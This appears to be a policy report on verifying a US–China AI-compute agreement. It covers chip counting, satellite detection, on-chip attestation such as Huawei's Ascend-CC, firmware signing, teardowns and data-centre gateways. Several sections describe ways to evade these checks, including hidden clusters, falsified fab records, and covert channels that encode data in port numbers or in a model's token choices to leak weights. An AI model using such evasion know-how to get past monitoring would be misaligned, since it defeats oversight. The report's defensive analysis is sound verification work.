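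A teardown, in which engineers open a finished product and examine the dies, still shows outsiders the size of a die and often who made it, but not how many others exist. SemiAnalysis describes its yield assumptions for SMIC as conservative and calculates that with slightly better yields, the company could make several million Ascend dies using a smaller share of its capacity. That much uncertainty may be acceptable for judging export controls, but an agreement that limited the number of chips would need a much more accurate count.

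### The Ascend dies that TSMC made

The best test so far of whether anyone notices where AI chip dies end up came in 2024, when TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after ordering records and a teardown pointed to a link with Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo had ordered a chip closely resembling Huawei's Ascend 910, and that the research firm TechInsights had identified TSMC as the manufacturer of the 910B. Sophgo denied any links to Huawei.

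Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million dies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The analyst Lennart Heim put the number at around three million in Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, close to the figure McGuire gives for 2023 and 2024 together. Making even two million dies would have taken at least 25,000 wafers, assuming 80 dies per wafer and no defects.

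The number of processors is even more uncertain. Two million dies could make a million 910Cs, but Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* gives the CSIS estimate as about 750,000, which implies that a quarter of the dies would be lost. Heim's three million dies would make 1.4 to 1.5 million 910Cs, with hardly any losses. The high estimate is about twice the low one, partly because nobody outside Huawei and its suppliers knows the packaging yield.

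TSMC presumably knew how many wafers it had made for this customer, but it failed to establish in time who would use them. Another company's teardown revealed the user only after the dies had reached China. The Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the 910C also came from closely watched suppliers, though some of it may have reached China legally, since the United States did not restrict its export until December 2024.

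The Sophgo case shows that a factory count is of little use if tracking stops when the customer collects the order. It does not prove that a chain of custody would fail, because none existed. Under the scheme described above, Sophgo's dies would have had to reappear in declared processors and then in declared data centres, and two million missing dies would have been hard to explain.

US rules are moving towards closer checks on customers. In August 2026 a member of Congress was still asking the government to enforce an earlier rule on such checks (Tom's Hardware, *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*). A new rule in November stops fabs from relying on a customer's own description of a chip's performance. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers in response (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). The new rule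 should make it harder to order an AI chip under a false description, but it does not cover what happens to the chip after delivery.

### Does concentration make monitoring feasible?

Koopmanschap and Barten base their case for monitoring production on the small number of companies that make the essential parts. Their argument also applies to the practical work of monitoring SMIC and CXMT, since a few teams of inspectors could cover the main sites.

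It fits less well politically. Their last resort is to halt production, but if SMIC refused inspections, only China could shut it down, unless others sabotaged it or successfully cut off its foreign parts and servicing. The two authors leave out sovereignty and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their claim is best understood as being about what inspectors could do once a state had agreed to let them in.

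They also argue that a fab able to make frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. This is probably right for chips like Nvidia's latest, which need the most advanced processes. But a state could settle for less advanced chips. SMIC makes useful AI chips without EUV machines, so a covert fab would need only DUV machines. China cannot yet make enough DUV machines of its own, but it has bought several hundred ASML systems in recent years, according to an October 2026 headline from HardverFokusz.hu. It could in principle move some of those to a secret site, but it would still have to hide the building, its power and chemical supplies, and a large skilled workforce.

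Cheating inside a declared fab would be much easier. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, needs 12,500 processors with the specified performance of a 910C, or 25,000 working dies. At a 30% yield, the illustrative fab would need about 1,040 wafers to make them, which is three days' production and less than 1% of the year's. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the wafers to rule out a diversion of that size. They could realistically do this if they were in the building every day, but not by relying on estimates from outside. For the next several years, false records at SMIC are therefore a stronger reason to doubt production monitoring than covert fabs are.

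### Chips that existed before the agreement

Inspectors cannot watch the production of chips that have already been made, so they depend on owners' declarations. Baker and colleagues expect existing chips to be a challenge but think inspectors could verify the locations and owners of many of them.

Knowing who owns a chip is much easier than knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced most leading AI chips to an owner but had identified the facilities for only 15% of them. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for even after further tracing, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

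The dies from TSMC would make China's first declaration especially hard to check. TSMC's records could show how many dies it delivered, but not how many became working processors. If China declared 750,000 processors made from those dies, it might have lost many dies in packaging, or it might be hiding another 750,000 processors. At 0.8 H100-equivalents each, the hidden processors would equal 600,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 60 clusters at the satellite detection limit. Inspectors could ask to see the scrap, but the plants had no reason to keep it.

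### Can satellites find hidden clusters?

The verifier has to find in the field any chips that the factory count misses. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. That figure comes from a test of an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The largest one it missed drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test gives no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the real limit could lie anywhere in that range.

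The larger sites stand out because of their cooling towers, which become economical at around 5 to 10 megawatts. A 2,000-square-metre building can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the United States, only about 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but Chinese industrial districts may contain more small buildings with heavy cooling.

Electricity records can help if the verifier has access to them, since a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because some Chinese sites are missing from it. That is few enough for inspectors to visit them all if they are given access.

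Deliberate concealment makes all of this less reliable. A state could put a data centre underground, pump the heat into a lake or river, or build it inside a power station, where a large electrical load attracts less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be hard to hide.

### Are inefficient chips easier to find?

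Less efficient chips do make a cluster more visible. At the 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent of Huawei's Horinger data centre, a 10-megawatt site would hold only about 4,800 H100-equivalents, compared with 10,000 if it used H100s. If Ascend chips also fall as far short of their specifications as the 910C did in DeepSeek's tests, the site's useful computing power would drop to about 3,600 H100-equivalents. Satellites could therefore reveal a Chinese cluster with roughly a third to a half of the computing power of an equally visible H100 cluster.

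This advantage may not last. Horinger's chips are older models, and newer processes should reduce the power needed for the same work. A state could also declare its Ascends and hide smuggled Nvidia chips in the secret data centre, where their lower power consumption would be most useful.

A state could also divide the cluster and spread its training runs over many sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small ones. To keep every site below 10 megawatts, a state hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would need more than 20 sites with chips like those at Horinger, but just over 10 with H100s. Each additional site needs a building, a power connection and staff, any of which could reveal it to an informant or an intelligence agency.

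## Can a chip made by a rival state vouch for its own work?

A verifier who counts chips and searches for hidden clusters would learn where the hardware is, but not what it computes. The most direct evidence of the computation would be a record that the chip itself signs. Huawei researchers have built most of the necessary features into an Ascend chip, and large models ran almost as fast as before. But Huawei signs the software that would produce the record, and an American verifier has little reason to accept Huawei's signature as proof, just as a Chinese verifier has little reason to accept Nvidia's.

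### How a chip proves what software it runs

A chip starts in stages. The first is a small program that the maker fixes in the chip's read-only memory, and each stage loads the next, up to the firmware and operating system that control what the chip can do. With secure boot, each stage checks a digital signature on the next before running it. The maker creates these signatures with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. If anyone changes the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the chip does not start.

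Secure boot alone gives a distant verifier no evidence, because any computer could send a message that secure boot is on. The chip therefore also needs its own private key, which makers can burn into fuses during production. The part of the chip that holds this key is called the root of trust.

With that key, the chip can attest to its software in four steps:

1. While starting up, the chip computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each piece of software it loads. Engineers call this measured boot.
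2. The verifier sends a random number, so that the owner cannot replay an old answer.
3. The chip signs the random number together with the fingerprints.
4. The verifier checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.

For the last step, the verifier needs a certificate linking the key to a real chip and a list of correct fingerprints. Both normally come from the chip's maker.

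Confidential computing builds on attestation to let people who distrust each other share data for one agreed purpose. They inspect a program in advance, encrypt their data, and give the decryption keys only to a chip that has attested to running that program. The hardware then keeps the machine's owner out while the program runs. A verifier could test a prover's model this way without seeing its weights, and the prover would not see the test questions. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. MIRI points out that a developer might substitute a weaker model, so the verifier also has to establish which model it is testing.

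Nvidia's H100 offers all of these features, but Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) note in *ASCEND-CC* that it relies on a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off area on the server's ordinary processor. Anyone who trusts an H100's attestation is therefore also trusting the maker of that processor and the operating system inside the sealed area. Nvidia also offers confidential computing on the later B100.

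### From attestation to a record of work

An attestation describes a chip's software at one moment, but verifying an agreement requires a history of what the chip did. Baker and colleagues outline how the system software could produce that history. When loading a job, the owner declares whether it is training or inference and which parts of memory hold the model weights and the data. The software checks the declaration against the code and the data moving through the chip, then signs a certificate. Tuesday's certificate for a training run should begin with the same weights that Monday's ended with, and a mismatch would show that some work is missing.

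Checking the declaration is difficult because the owner may try to disguise the job. For example, the owner could encode the weights of a prohibited model in output that looks harmless. The software therefore has to examine activity inside the cluster as well as what enters and leaves it. Training has a recognisable pattern, in which the chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights. But Baker and colleagues still consider it an unsolved problem to reliably identify code, weights and data that the owner is trying to hide.

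The owner could also withhold a certificate that reveals a violation. One defence is for each chip to count the certificates it issues on a counter that only goes up. If the counter reads 90 and the owner hands over 88 certificates, two are missing. The verifier could also check whether the certificates account for all available chip-hours. A stricter option is a licence that expires unless the chip regularly submits its certificates. All three defences depend on every chip in the cluster running the approved software, so Baker and colleagues suggest that chips check one another's certificates before exchanging data.

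The H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and traffic over its links, so these counters would be the cheapest starting point for a record of the chip's work. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop proper metering, and another four years to get it into enough chips.

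### Huawei's prototype

In July 2024, researchers at Huawei's Zurich laboratory and the university ETH Zurich described Ascend-CC, a confidential computing system for the Ascend 910A, a predecessor of the 910B and 910C. It is designed for three parties that distrust one another: a company that owns a model, a customer with private data, and a cloud provider that owns the machines. The design treats the entire host server as hostile, so the parties have to trust only the Ascend chip. In this respect it requires less trust than Nvidia's H100.

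The 910A has a hardware security module, a part of the chip reserved for security functions, and Huawei embeds a root key in the chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, its control processor checks that Huawei signed the firmware and records a measurement of it. The model owner and the customer each receive the signed measurement while agreeing on a secret key with the chip, and can refuse to continue if the cloud provider has installed an old or altered version of the firmware.

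The model and the data then arrive encrypted. The host normally has direct access to the chip's memory, so it could copy the model as soon as the chip decrypted it. To prevent this, the firmware deletes the entries that connect the host to that memory. Decryption starts only after the memory manager confirms the deletion, and if the deletion fails, the run stops. Once the model finishes, the firmware encrypts the result with the customer's key before the host regains access to that part of memory.

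A hostile server could still cheat by changing the instructions it sends to the chip. It sends an AI job as a queue of small tasks, such as copying two matrices to the chip, multiplying them and copying the result back, and it could add a task that copies the model's weights into the result. Ascend-CC therefore attests to each task. The model owner computes an authentication code, a kind of checksum that requires a secret key, over the programs for all three tasks in order. The customer adds another code covering the memory addresses where the programs start. The chip recomputes both codes before it decrypts the weights, and stops if either differs.

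The team measured how much these steps slowed inference:

| Model | Length of input | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 50 tokens | 16.03% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 100 tokens | 13.74% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | About 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| Llama-3-ChatQA, 8 billion parameters | About 2,000 tokens | 0.028% |

The relative slowdown shrinks for larger models and longer inputs because they need far more computation, while the extra steps take little time. Loading the small model took 50% to 71% longer, but loading happens only once per session. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for large models.

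The tests were much smaller than an agreement would require. They used models that fitted on one chip and answered one request at a time, and they did not include training. The researchers also excluded side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from signals such as power use.

Ascend-CC also has a different purpose, which is to protect the cloud provider's customer and the model owner, both of whom have good reason to make the checks work, from the provider. In a state's own training project, one organisation might own the model, the data and the machines. That organisation would hold all the keys and could approve any task. A foreign verifier would learn nothing unless the firmware also produced records for the verifier.

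It is unclear whether the Ascend chips Huawei now sells offer these features. Baker and colleagues cite only the 2024 prototype for Huawei's confidential computing. Huawei's researchers needed to change only software, including the firmware, so the company could in principle add the features to chips already in use. A verifier would need to check whether each model, including the Ascend 950, has them.

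### Who signs the firmware?

A cloud customer can reasonably rely on Huawei's signature, because the customer mainly fears the cloud provider, and Huawei would lose business if it helped the provider cheat. An agreement between states removes that protection, because the government under inspection has authority over both Huawei and the cloud provider. Baker and colleagues therefore assume that the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user may all collude against the verifier. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, also treats collusion as a separate threat and rates the severity of different combinations of dishonest parties.

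If Huawei cooperated with its government, it could sign firmware that left prohibited jobs out of the chips' records, and the attestation would still pass every check. It could also keep copies of the chips' private keys and use them to sign records of work that never happened. The verifier would then have no reason to believe the attestation, even if all the security features worked.

The direction of the distrust depends on who made the chips and where they are.

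| Chips under inspection | Verifier | Who has reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips in China | United States | The verifier, because a Chinese company signs the firmware |
| Nvidia chips in the United States | China | The verifier, because an American company signs the firmware |
| Nvidia chips in China | United States | The owner, who may fear hidden functions that serve Washington |

Current signing arrangements suit the verifier only in the last case, which becomes less common as Chinese buyers replace Nvidia chips with domestic ones.

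### Suspicion on both sides

China has publicly raised its own doubts about the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It did not publish technical evidence with the summons. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, but a denial could not settle the matter. To prove that a chip has no hidden function, someone would have to examine a design with tens of billions of transistors and then show that the factory followed it.

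The lawmakers' calls had already led to a bill, the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to prevent the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would require a way to check chips' locations through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

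The Chip Security Act was not law in early December 2026. In mid-November, lawmakers were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the Senate's annual defence bill. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). If these are the same three bills, the Chip Security Act is close to passing, since Congress has approved a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The main bill of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would also reduce the number of new chips in China whose signatures an American verifier might accept.

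A location check could also help enforce an agreement. But if Washington imposes it on exported chips, it looks to Beijing much like the tracking function China's regulator warned about. It would be acceptable if both states had examined it and agreed on who controls it, even though the technology may be identical.

China has begun to certify its own AI chips. On 26 May 2026 two state evaluation centres, named in MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026), published results for nine domestic products. DigiTimes (2026) reports that all nine, including Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910, passed at Level I, and that the evaluation system had not covered AI chips before. The chips come from seven makers, but Li (2026), in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*, notes that Cambricon and Kunlunxin are missing. Approval opens the way to government purchases, according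 to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. The certification may reassure a Chinese ministry, but to rely on it, a foreign verifier would have to trust the two centres, which belong to the state under inspection.

### Could the owner break an honestly made chip?

Even if the maker is honest, the owner might defeat the chip's security. Baker and colleagues list six problems with relying on features inside AI chips.

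| Problem | What Baker and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification |
| Weak security practices | Chip companies rarely ask leading outside researchers to attack their designs |
| Pressure for performance | Stronger security can slow a chip or delay its release |
| Untrusted supply chain | The verifier may distrust both the designer and the factory |
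| Untrusted surroundings | The owner controls the building and the software around the chip |
| Little room for repair | Makers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after production |

Repair could be extremely expensive. Nvidia shipped about four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Apple has made recent iPhones much harder to break into than those of the early 2010s, but in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

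The Ascend 910A looks better than Nvidia's leading chips in one respect, because it has a dedicated hardware security module, while Nvidia's use a processor with broader duties. Security experts told Baker and colleagues that a dedicated module is easier to protect, but one of them also said that researchers had broken the security of every such module they had managed to obtain.

Ansari argues that governance hardware need only be tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find, as with the seals used in nuclear inspections. This is a more realistic standard than being unbreakable for chips in a declared data centre, where inspectors can examine a random sample. It does not protect against the maker, though, because a chip that the factory altered before delivery has no broken seal.

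### Open designs for the security parts

Publishing the design can reduce reliance on the maker. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes adding fully open-source security hardware to AI chips, so that every party to an agreement can examine it. The two states would not have to publish the rest of the processor, which contains most of the commercial secrets. For the root of trust, they could start from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs that Ansari mentions.

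A small design is also easier to check thoroughly. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification, takes a lot of work and becomes very difficult for large systems. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, while some hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines separate, have only tens of thousands. Baker and colleagues think better AI tools could reduce the work these proofs require and extend them to more complex designs.

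However, a verifier cannot tell from a published design what is in the finished chip. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected in a way that controls it. To rule this out, reviewers would also need to see the surrounding circuits, including some that Huawei or Nvidia would prefer to keep secret.

### Comparing chips with their design files

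Inspectors could take finished chips apart to look for hidden changes that make a chip behave differently from its specification. They would pick chips at random, remove the layers one at a time and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. They would then compare the images with the layout file the designer supplied, and check that the layout matches the circuit in the published design. Finally, reviewers would have to examine the circuit for functions that should not be there.

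Modern chips have up to 100 layers and features only nanometres across, so examining one layer by layer is slow and destroys the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by examining a different layer on each of many copies, or by scanning only the security module. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends design audits and random teardowns to guard against tampering in the supply chain.

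As in the search for missing processors, a small random sample is enough if a cheat needs many altered chips. If a fraction p of the chips is altered and inspectors take n of them apart, the chance that at least one altered chip is in the sample is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a state has altered 10,000 of its 100,000 declared chips, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one altered chip. At the H100 price used above, those 30 chips would cost $900,000, not counting the microscope work. The inspectors should take them from working data centres, because a factory that knew which chips would be examined could supply unaltered ones.

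This calculation assumes that inspectors recognise any altered chip they examine. If the maker alters every chip, inspectors need to sample only one, but sampling more does not help if their method misses the change. A change made at the factory might be too subtle to show up in the images. A change already in the design would appear in both the chip and the design file, so the two would match.

Chinese chips are the harder case because a Chinese company designs them and, increasingly, another Chinese company makes them. Baker and colleagues observe that hardware security research often assumes an untrusted manufacturer, but less often an untrusted designer as well. Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German study of supply chains, has a chapter on a design house and a foundry that are both untrusted. But Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on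 reverse-engineering hardware and found that knowledge is scattered among separate research communities, which makes it hard to judge what these methods can do.

### Shared factories and shared keys

If the parties watched production together, they would have less need to take chips apart afterwards. They could agree on a design, check the files that go to the factory and guard the wafers until the finished chips leave. Any inspectors already at SMIC to count wafers could do part of this work. But checking that SMIC prints the right circuits would show them far more of its manufacturing process than counting does, and the United States currently uses export controls to limit that process. It is hard to imagine Beijing agreeing to this for its best AI chips, or Washington agreeing to it at a factory that makes Nvidia's.

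Rival states could more plausibly produce a small component together than an AI chip. Harack and colleagues propose narrow-purpose verification hardware for data centres, which would not need the most advanced manufacturing process and could be simple enough for both sides to examine. This hardware would still need a way to detect what the much larger AI chip beside it was doing.

The parties could also let the verifier, rather than the maker, approve the firmware. Baker and colleagues would do this by revoking the maker's signing key. The two sides would then need a new list of correct fingerprints, which they could create by jointly simulating an approved start-up.

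The verifier should probably not hold this authority alone, since it could then install firmware that spied on the prover or disabled its chips. Petrie describes a safer arrangement for the keys in his own design, which several independent parties must cooperate to use. If firmware needed both an American and a Chinese signature, neither government could secretly change it. But either could block an urgent security update, so the agreement would need an emergency procedure.

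New signing keys do not change the maker's program in read-only memory, and the maker may still have copies of the private keys that identify individual chips. The parties could supervise the creation of those private keys for new chips, but Ascends already in use would keep the root keys that Huawei gave them.

Petrie's design stores no secret on the chip. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the processor, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block prevents some essential function from working unless it has recently received a valid licence. The blocks need only public keys to check the licences, so an attacker who examined the chip would find no secret to steal. To use the chip without permission, the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Even 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

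But a licence controls whether a chip can run and does not record what it ran. It would also give whoever controls the licences the remote shutdown power that China accused Nvidia of having. Joint control would reduce that concern, though either side could stop the chips by withholding its approval.

### Combining the remedies

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines threats from design through to production and concludes that no single technique protects sufficiently against them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a finding about highly capable adversaries, which would certainly include the United States and China. It adds that nobody can patch such hardware alterations once the chips are in use.

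Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for chips whose compromise would do the most damage. They also suggest neutral verification authorities and ways to share factory data without revealing trade secrets. A neutral authority could help with design disclosure, since Huawei might give it files it would never show the US government, but both states would still have to agree on who was neutral.

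The measures complement one another. Open designs make it harder to hide a function in the circuit, teardowns reveal many changes made at the factory, and shared keys prevent either side from replacing the firmware without the other. A cheating state would have to get past all three, and would risk discovery each time inspectors opened another chip. Together, the measures might be enough for an agreement that also used other evidence, but they would be a weak basis for one that relied only on the chips' signatures, because a single successful alteration could falsify the records of every chip of that model.

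It would also take years, because the parties would have to agree on a design, persuade Huawei and Nvidia to adopt it, and wait for the new chips to replace the old ones. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest starting with methods closer to ready and adding on-chip checks later. Cankaya and colleagues go further, proposing a monitoring device outside the chips that does not need any processor trusted by both sides.

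## Can monitoring devices outside the chip work with any accelerator?

Monitoring devices at the edge of a data centre can work with almost any accelerator, because the traffic there is ordinary Ethernet whatever chips are inside. Deeper in the cluster, Nvidia, Google and Huawei connect their chips in different ways, so a device built for one maker's links may not work with another's. Power meters work on every chip, but a verifier has to learn how to interpret the readings for each chip model separately. Engineers have prototyped network taps, traffic limits and a power-measuring device, but the complete systems exist only as designs.

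### The chip as a sealed box

Rival states are unlikely to agree on a chip they both trust. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* therefore proposes watching the communication links into and out of the chips. The verifier treats the hardware as a sealed box and tries to account for everything that enters and leaves it. It then matters much less who designed the chip or whether a factory altered it.

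This works because secret computing is of little use unless someone can send instructions into the building and get the finished model or its answers out. Cankaya adds in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a state in an agreement wants its cheating to stay hidden. It therefore loses if the verifier catches it even once, whereas a state that attacks openly can keep trying. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain.

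The box has to be sealed, however, because an owner could otherwise smuggle data past the monitored links with a hidden radio or with signals on the power line. MIRI proposes combining enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, with parts that would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to stop them completely. At one kilobit per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but leaking a short answer to an important question could take only seconds.

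### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues proposed in June 2026 would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. They designed it mainly for clusters that run language models for customers. It works in four steps:

1. The data centre removes the internet encryption from incoming traffic, as many already do, and passes the traffic to the gateway. Outgoing traffic takes the same path in reverse.
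2. The gateway cleans the traffic of places where someone could hide a message, such as unused fields and the gaps between packets.
3. It computes a hash of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover stores the original data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching data to a trusted cluster for re-execution.

Neither side has to trust the other's processor, because each can use a passive optical splitter to watch what that processor sends. The splitter is made by fusing glass fibres so that part of the light goes down a second path, and it has no electronics that anyone could reprogram. A splitter on the line to the verifier gives the prover a copy of every hash. The prover computes the same hashes from its own data, so it would notice if the verifier's device sent anything else.

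The second step is harder than it looks because every internet connection has a port number that the sender can choose. A customer who picks port 5000 for "no" and 5001 for "yes" sends one secret bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests per second. The gateway replaces these numbers with random ones, but whoever supplies the random numbers could hide a message in them too. So the prover and the verifier each commit to a secret number, then reveal their numbers and combine them into one that neither could have chosen alone.

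The chance of detecting false records in the fourth step follows the same formula as for taking chips apart, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is now the share of false records and k the number of challenges. With 3,200 challenges, the verifier has a 96% chance of detecting a prover who misreports 0.1% of its records. The number of challenges needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. In a cluster of 100,000 chips with work spread evenly, 100 chips would produce 0.1% of the records.

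The prover's storage costs would be modest. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation that produces 200 million tokens (word fragments) per second. In a wasteful format that adds about 200 bytes to each token, a year of output would fill 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

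Each hash also has to cover enough text to stop the verifier from working out the prover's output. If each covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look for matches. Ten tokens per hash would make this impractical even for a specialised machine running for a month.

The gateway's main weakness is the models' output. A language model usually has several plausible next tokens, and a cheating owner could select among them to encode a hidden message. The verifier can detect most such messages by rerunning the work, but must tolerate some mismatches because rounding differs slightly between runs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. At that rate, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked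 hardware failures could carry only about one kilobit per day.

Closing this leak requires an exact rerun, which has to reproduce how the chip rounds numbers, and this depends on the chip's design. The gateway can collect evidence from any accelerator, but the verifier needs to know the chip's design to make full use of it.

The gateway also cannot detect secret work directly, because a hidden job that sends nothing out leaves no false record to sample. Cankaya and colleagues would look for such jobs by checking how busy the chips are and placing more taps inside the cluster.

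### Separating capture from evaluation

Cankaya's wider system for MIRI puts a gateway of this kind into a full inspection process. The devices on the cables only capture and hash data, so they can be simple, with no software to attack. All the complicated analysis happens later, in a separate environment. Because the prover must keep its records, inspectors can re-examine old ones with better software, and a cheat would have to guess what future software might find.

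The evaluation environment could be as small as three racks inside the prover's own data centre, with no connection to anything else. One computer comes from the prover's supply chain, one from the verifier's and one from a third party's. All three receive the same data, check it against the hashes and assess whether the work followed the rules. A result leaves the room only if the three computers agree. Normally, the result would list the hashes that passed and reveal nothing about the contents.

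A prover that cannot produce the data behind a hash has clearly failed the check, but a rerun that gives a different answer may be harder to interpret. The cause might be a false declaration, a software bug or a cosmic ray. An agreement would soon collapse if it treated every mismatch as cheating, but it would have to investigate some of them to deter cheating. The parties would therefore need to measure the normal error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate anything above it. That rate would probably differ between Nvidia and Ascend clusters, so they would need to measure it on each.

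Cankaya wants the system to fit existing AI hardware and to be installable within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. These targets suit Chinese accelerators and custom chips well, because nobody would have to redesign the chips. The number of chips inside each monitored perimeter is a bigger choice. For inference, a few hundred are enough, since all the chips that share one copy of a model can fit inside the perimeter. For training, the perimeter may have to enclose the whole cluster, or the verifier must tap the much faster links within the cluster.

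Training runs that span several buildings are harder still to monitor. In the discussion under *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the forum version of the paper, Cankaya calls them a tricky edge case because the links between data centres carry enormous amounts of data and are difficult to secure. He expects very large single sites to make such runs unnecessary. That may hold for the largest American developers, but a country with weaker chips and scattered sites could have more reason to combine its sites.

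The system could also check what is in a machine's memory. The verifier would fill the memory with random data and then ask for pieces from unpredictable positions. Local memory responds in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one to two microseconds. A late answer would suggest the owner had moved the data to make room for something else. The verifier would need to know the memory capacity and normal response times of each type of server. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

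### A guard processor beside each chip

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), the proposal for open-source security hardware, would put the monitor much closer to the computation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a guarantee processor that observes an accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the accelerator from tampering. The guarantee processor could then sign a certificate of compliance without revealing the owner's data.

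Chip makers could build these parts into new accelerators, but Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace chips without them in frontier development. Adding the parts to finished accelerators would be faster. Petrie and Aarne consider this especially useful in countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips, including China.

The guarantee processor could draw on five sources of data. Petrie and Aarne prefer sources that are consistent across accelerators, because each exception needs its own engineering. The last column of the table shows how consistent each source is.

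| Data source | What it could show | Does it carry over between chip types? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model and the state of the work | Partly: many chips use high-bandwidth memory, but access and data layout differ |
| Instructions | Which operations the chip received | Poorly: each chip family has its own instructions |
| Network traffic | How chips share a large job | Well on Ethernet, poorly on proprietary links |
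| Performance counters | Operations, memory use and link use | Poorly: each maker defines its own counters |
| Power use | How hard the chip is working, and roughly at what | Well as a measurement, but its meaning differs by model |

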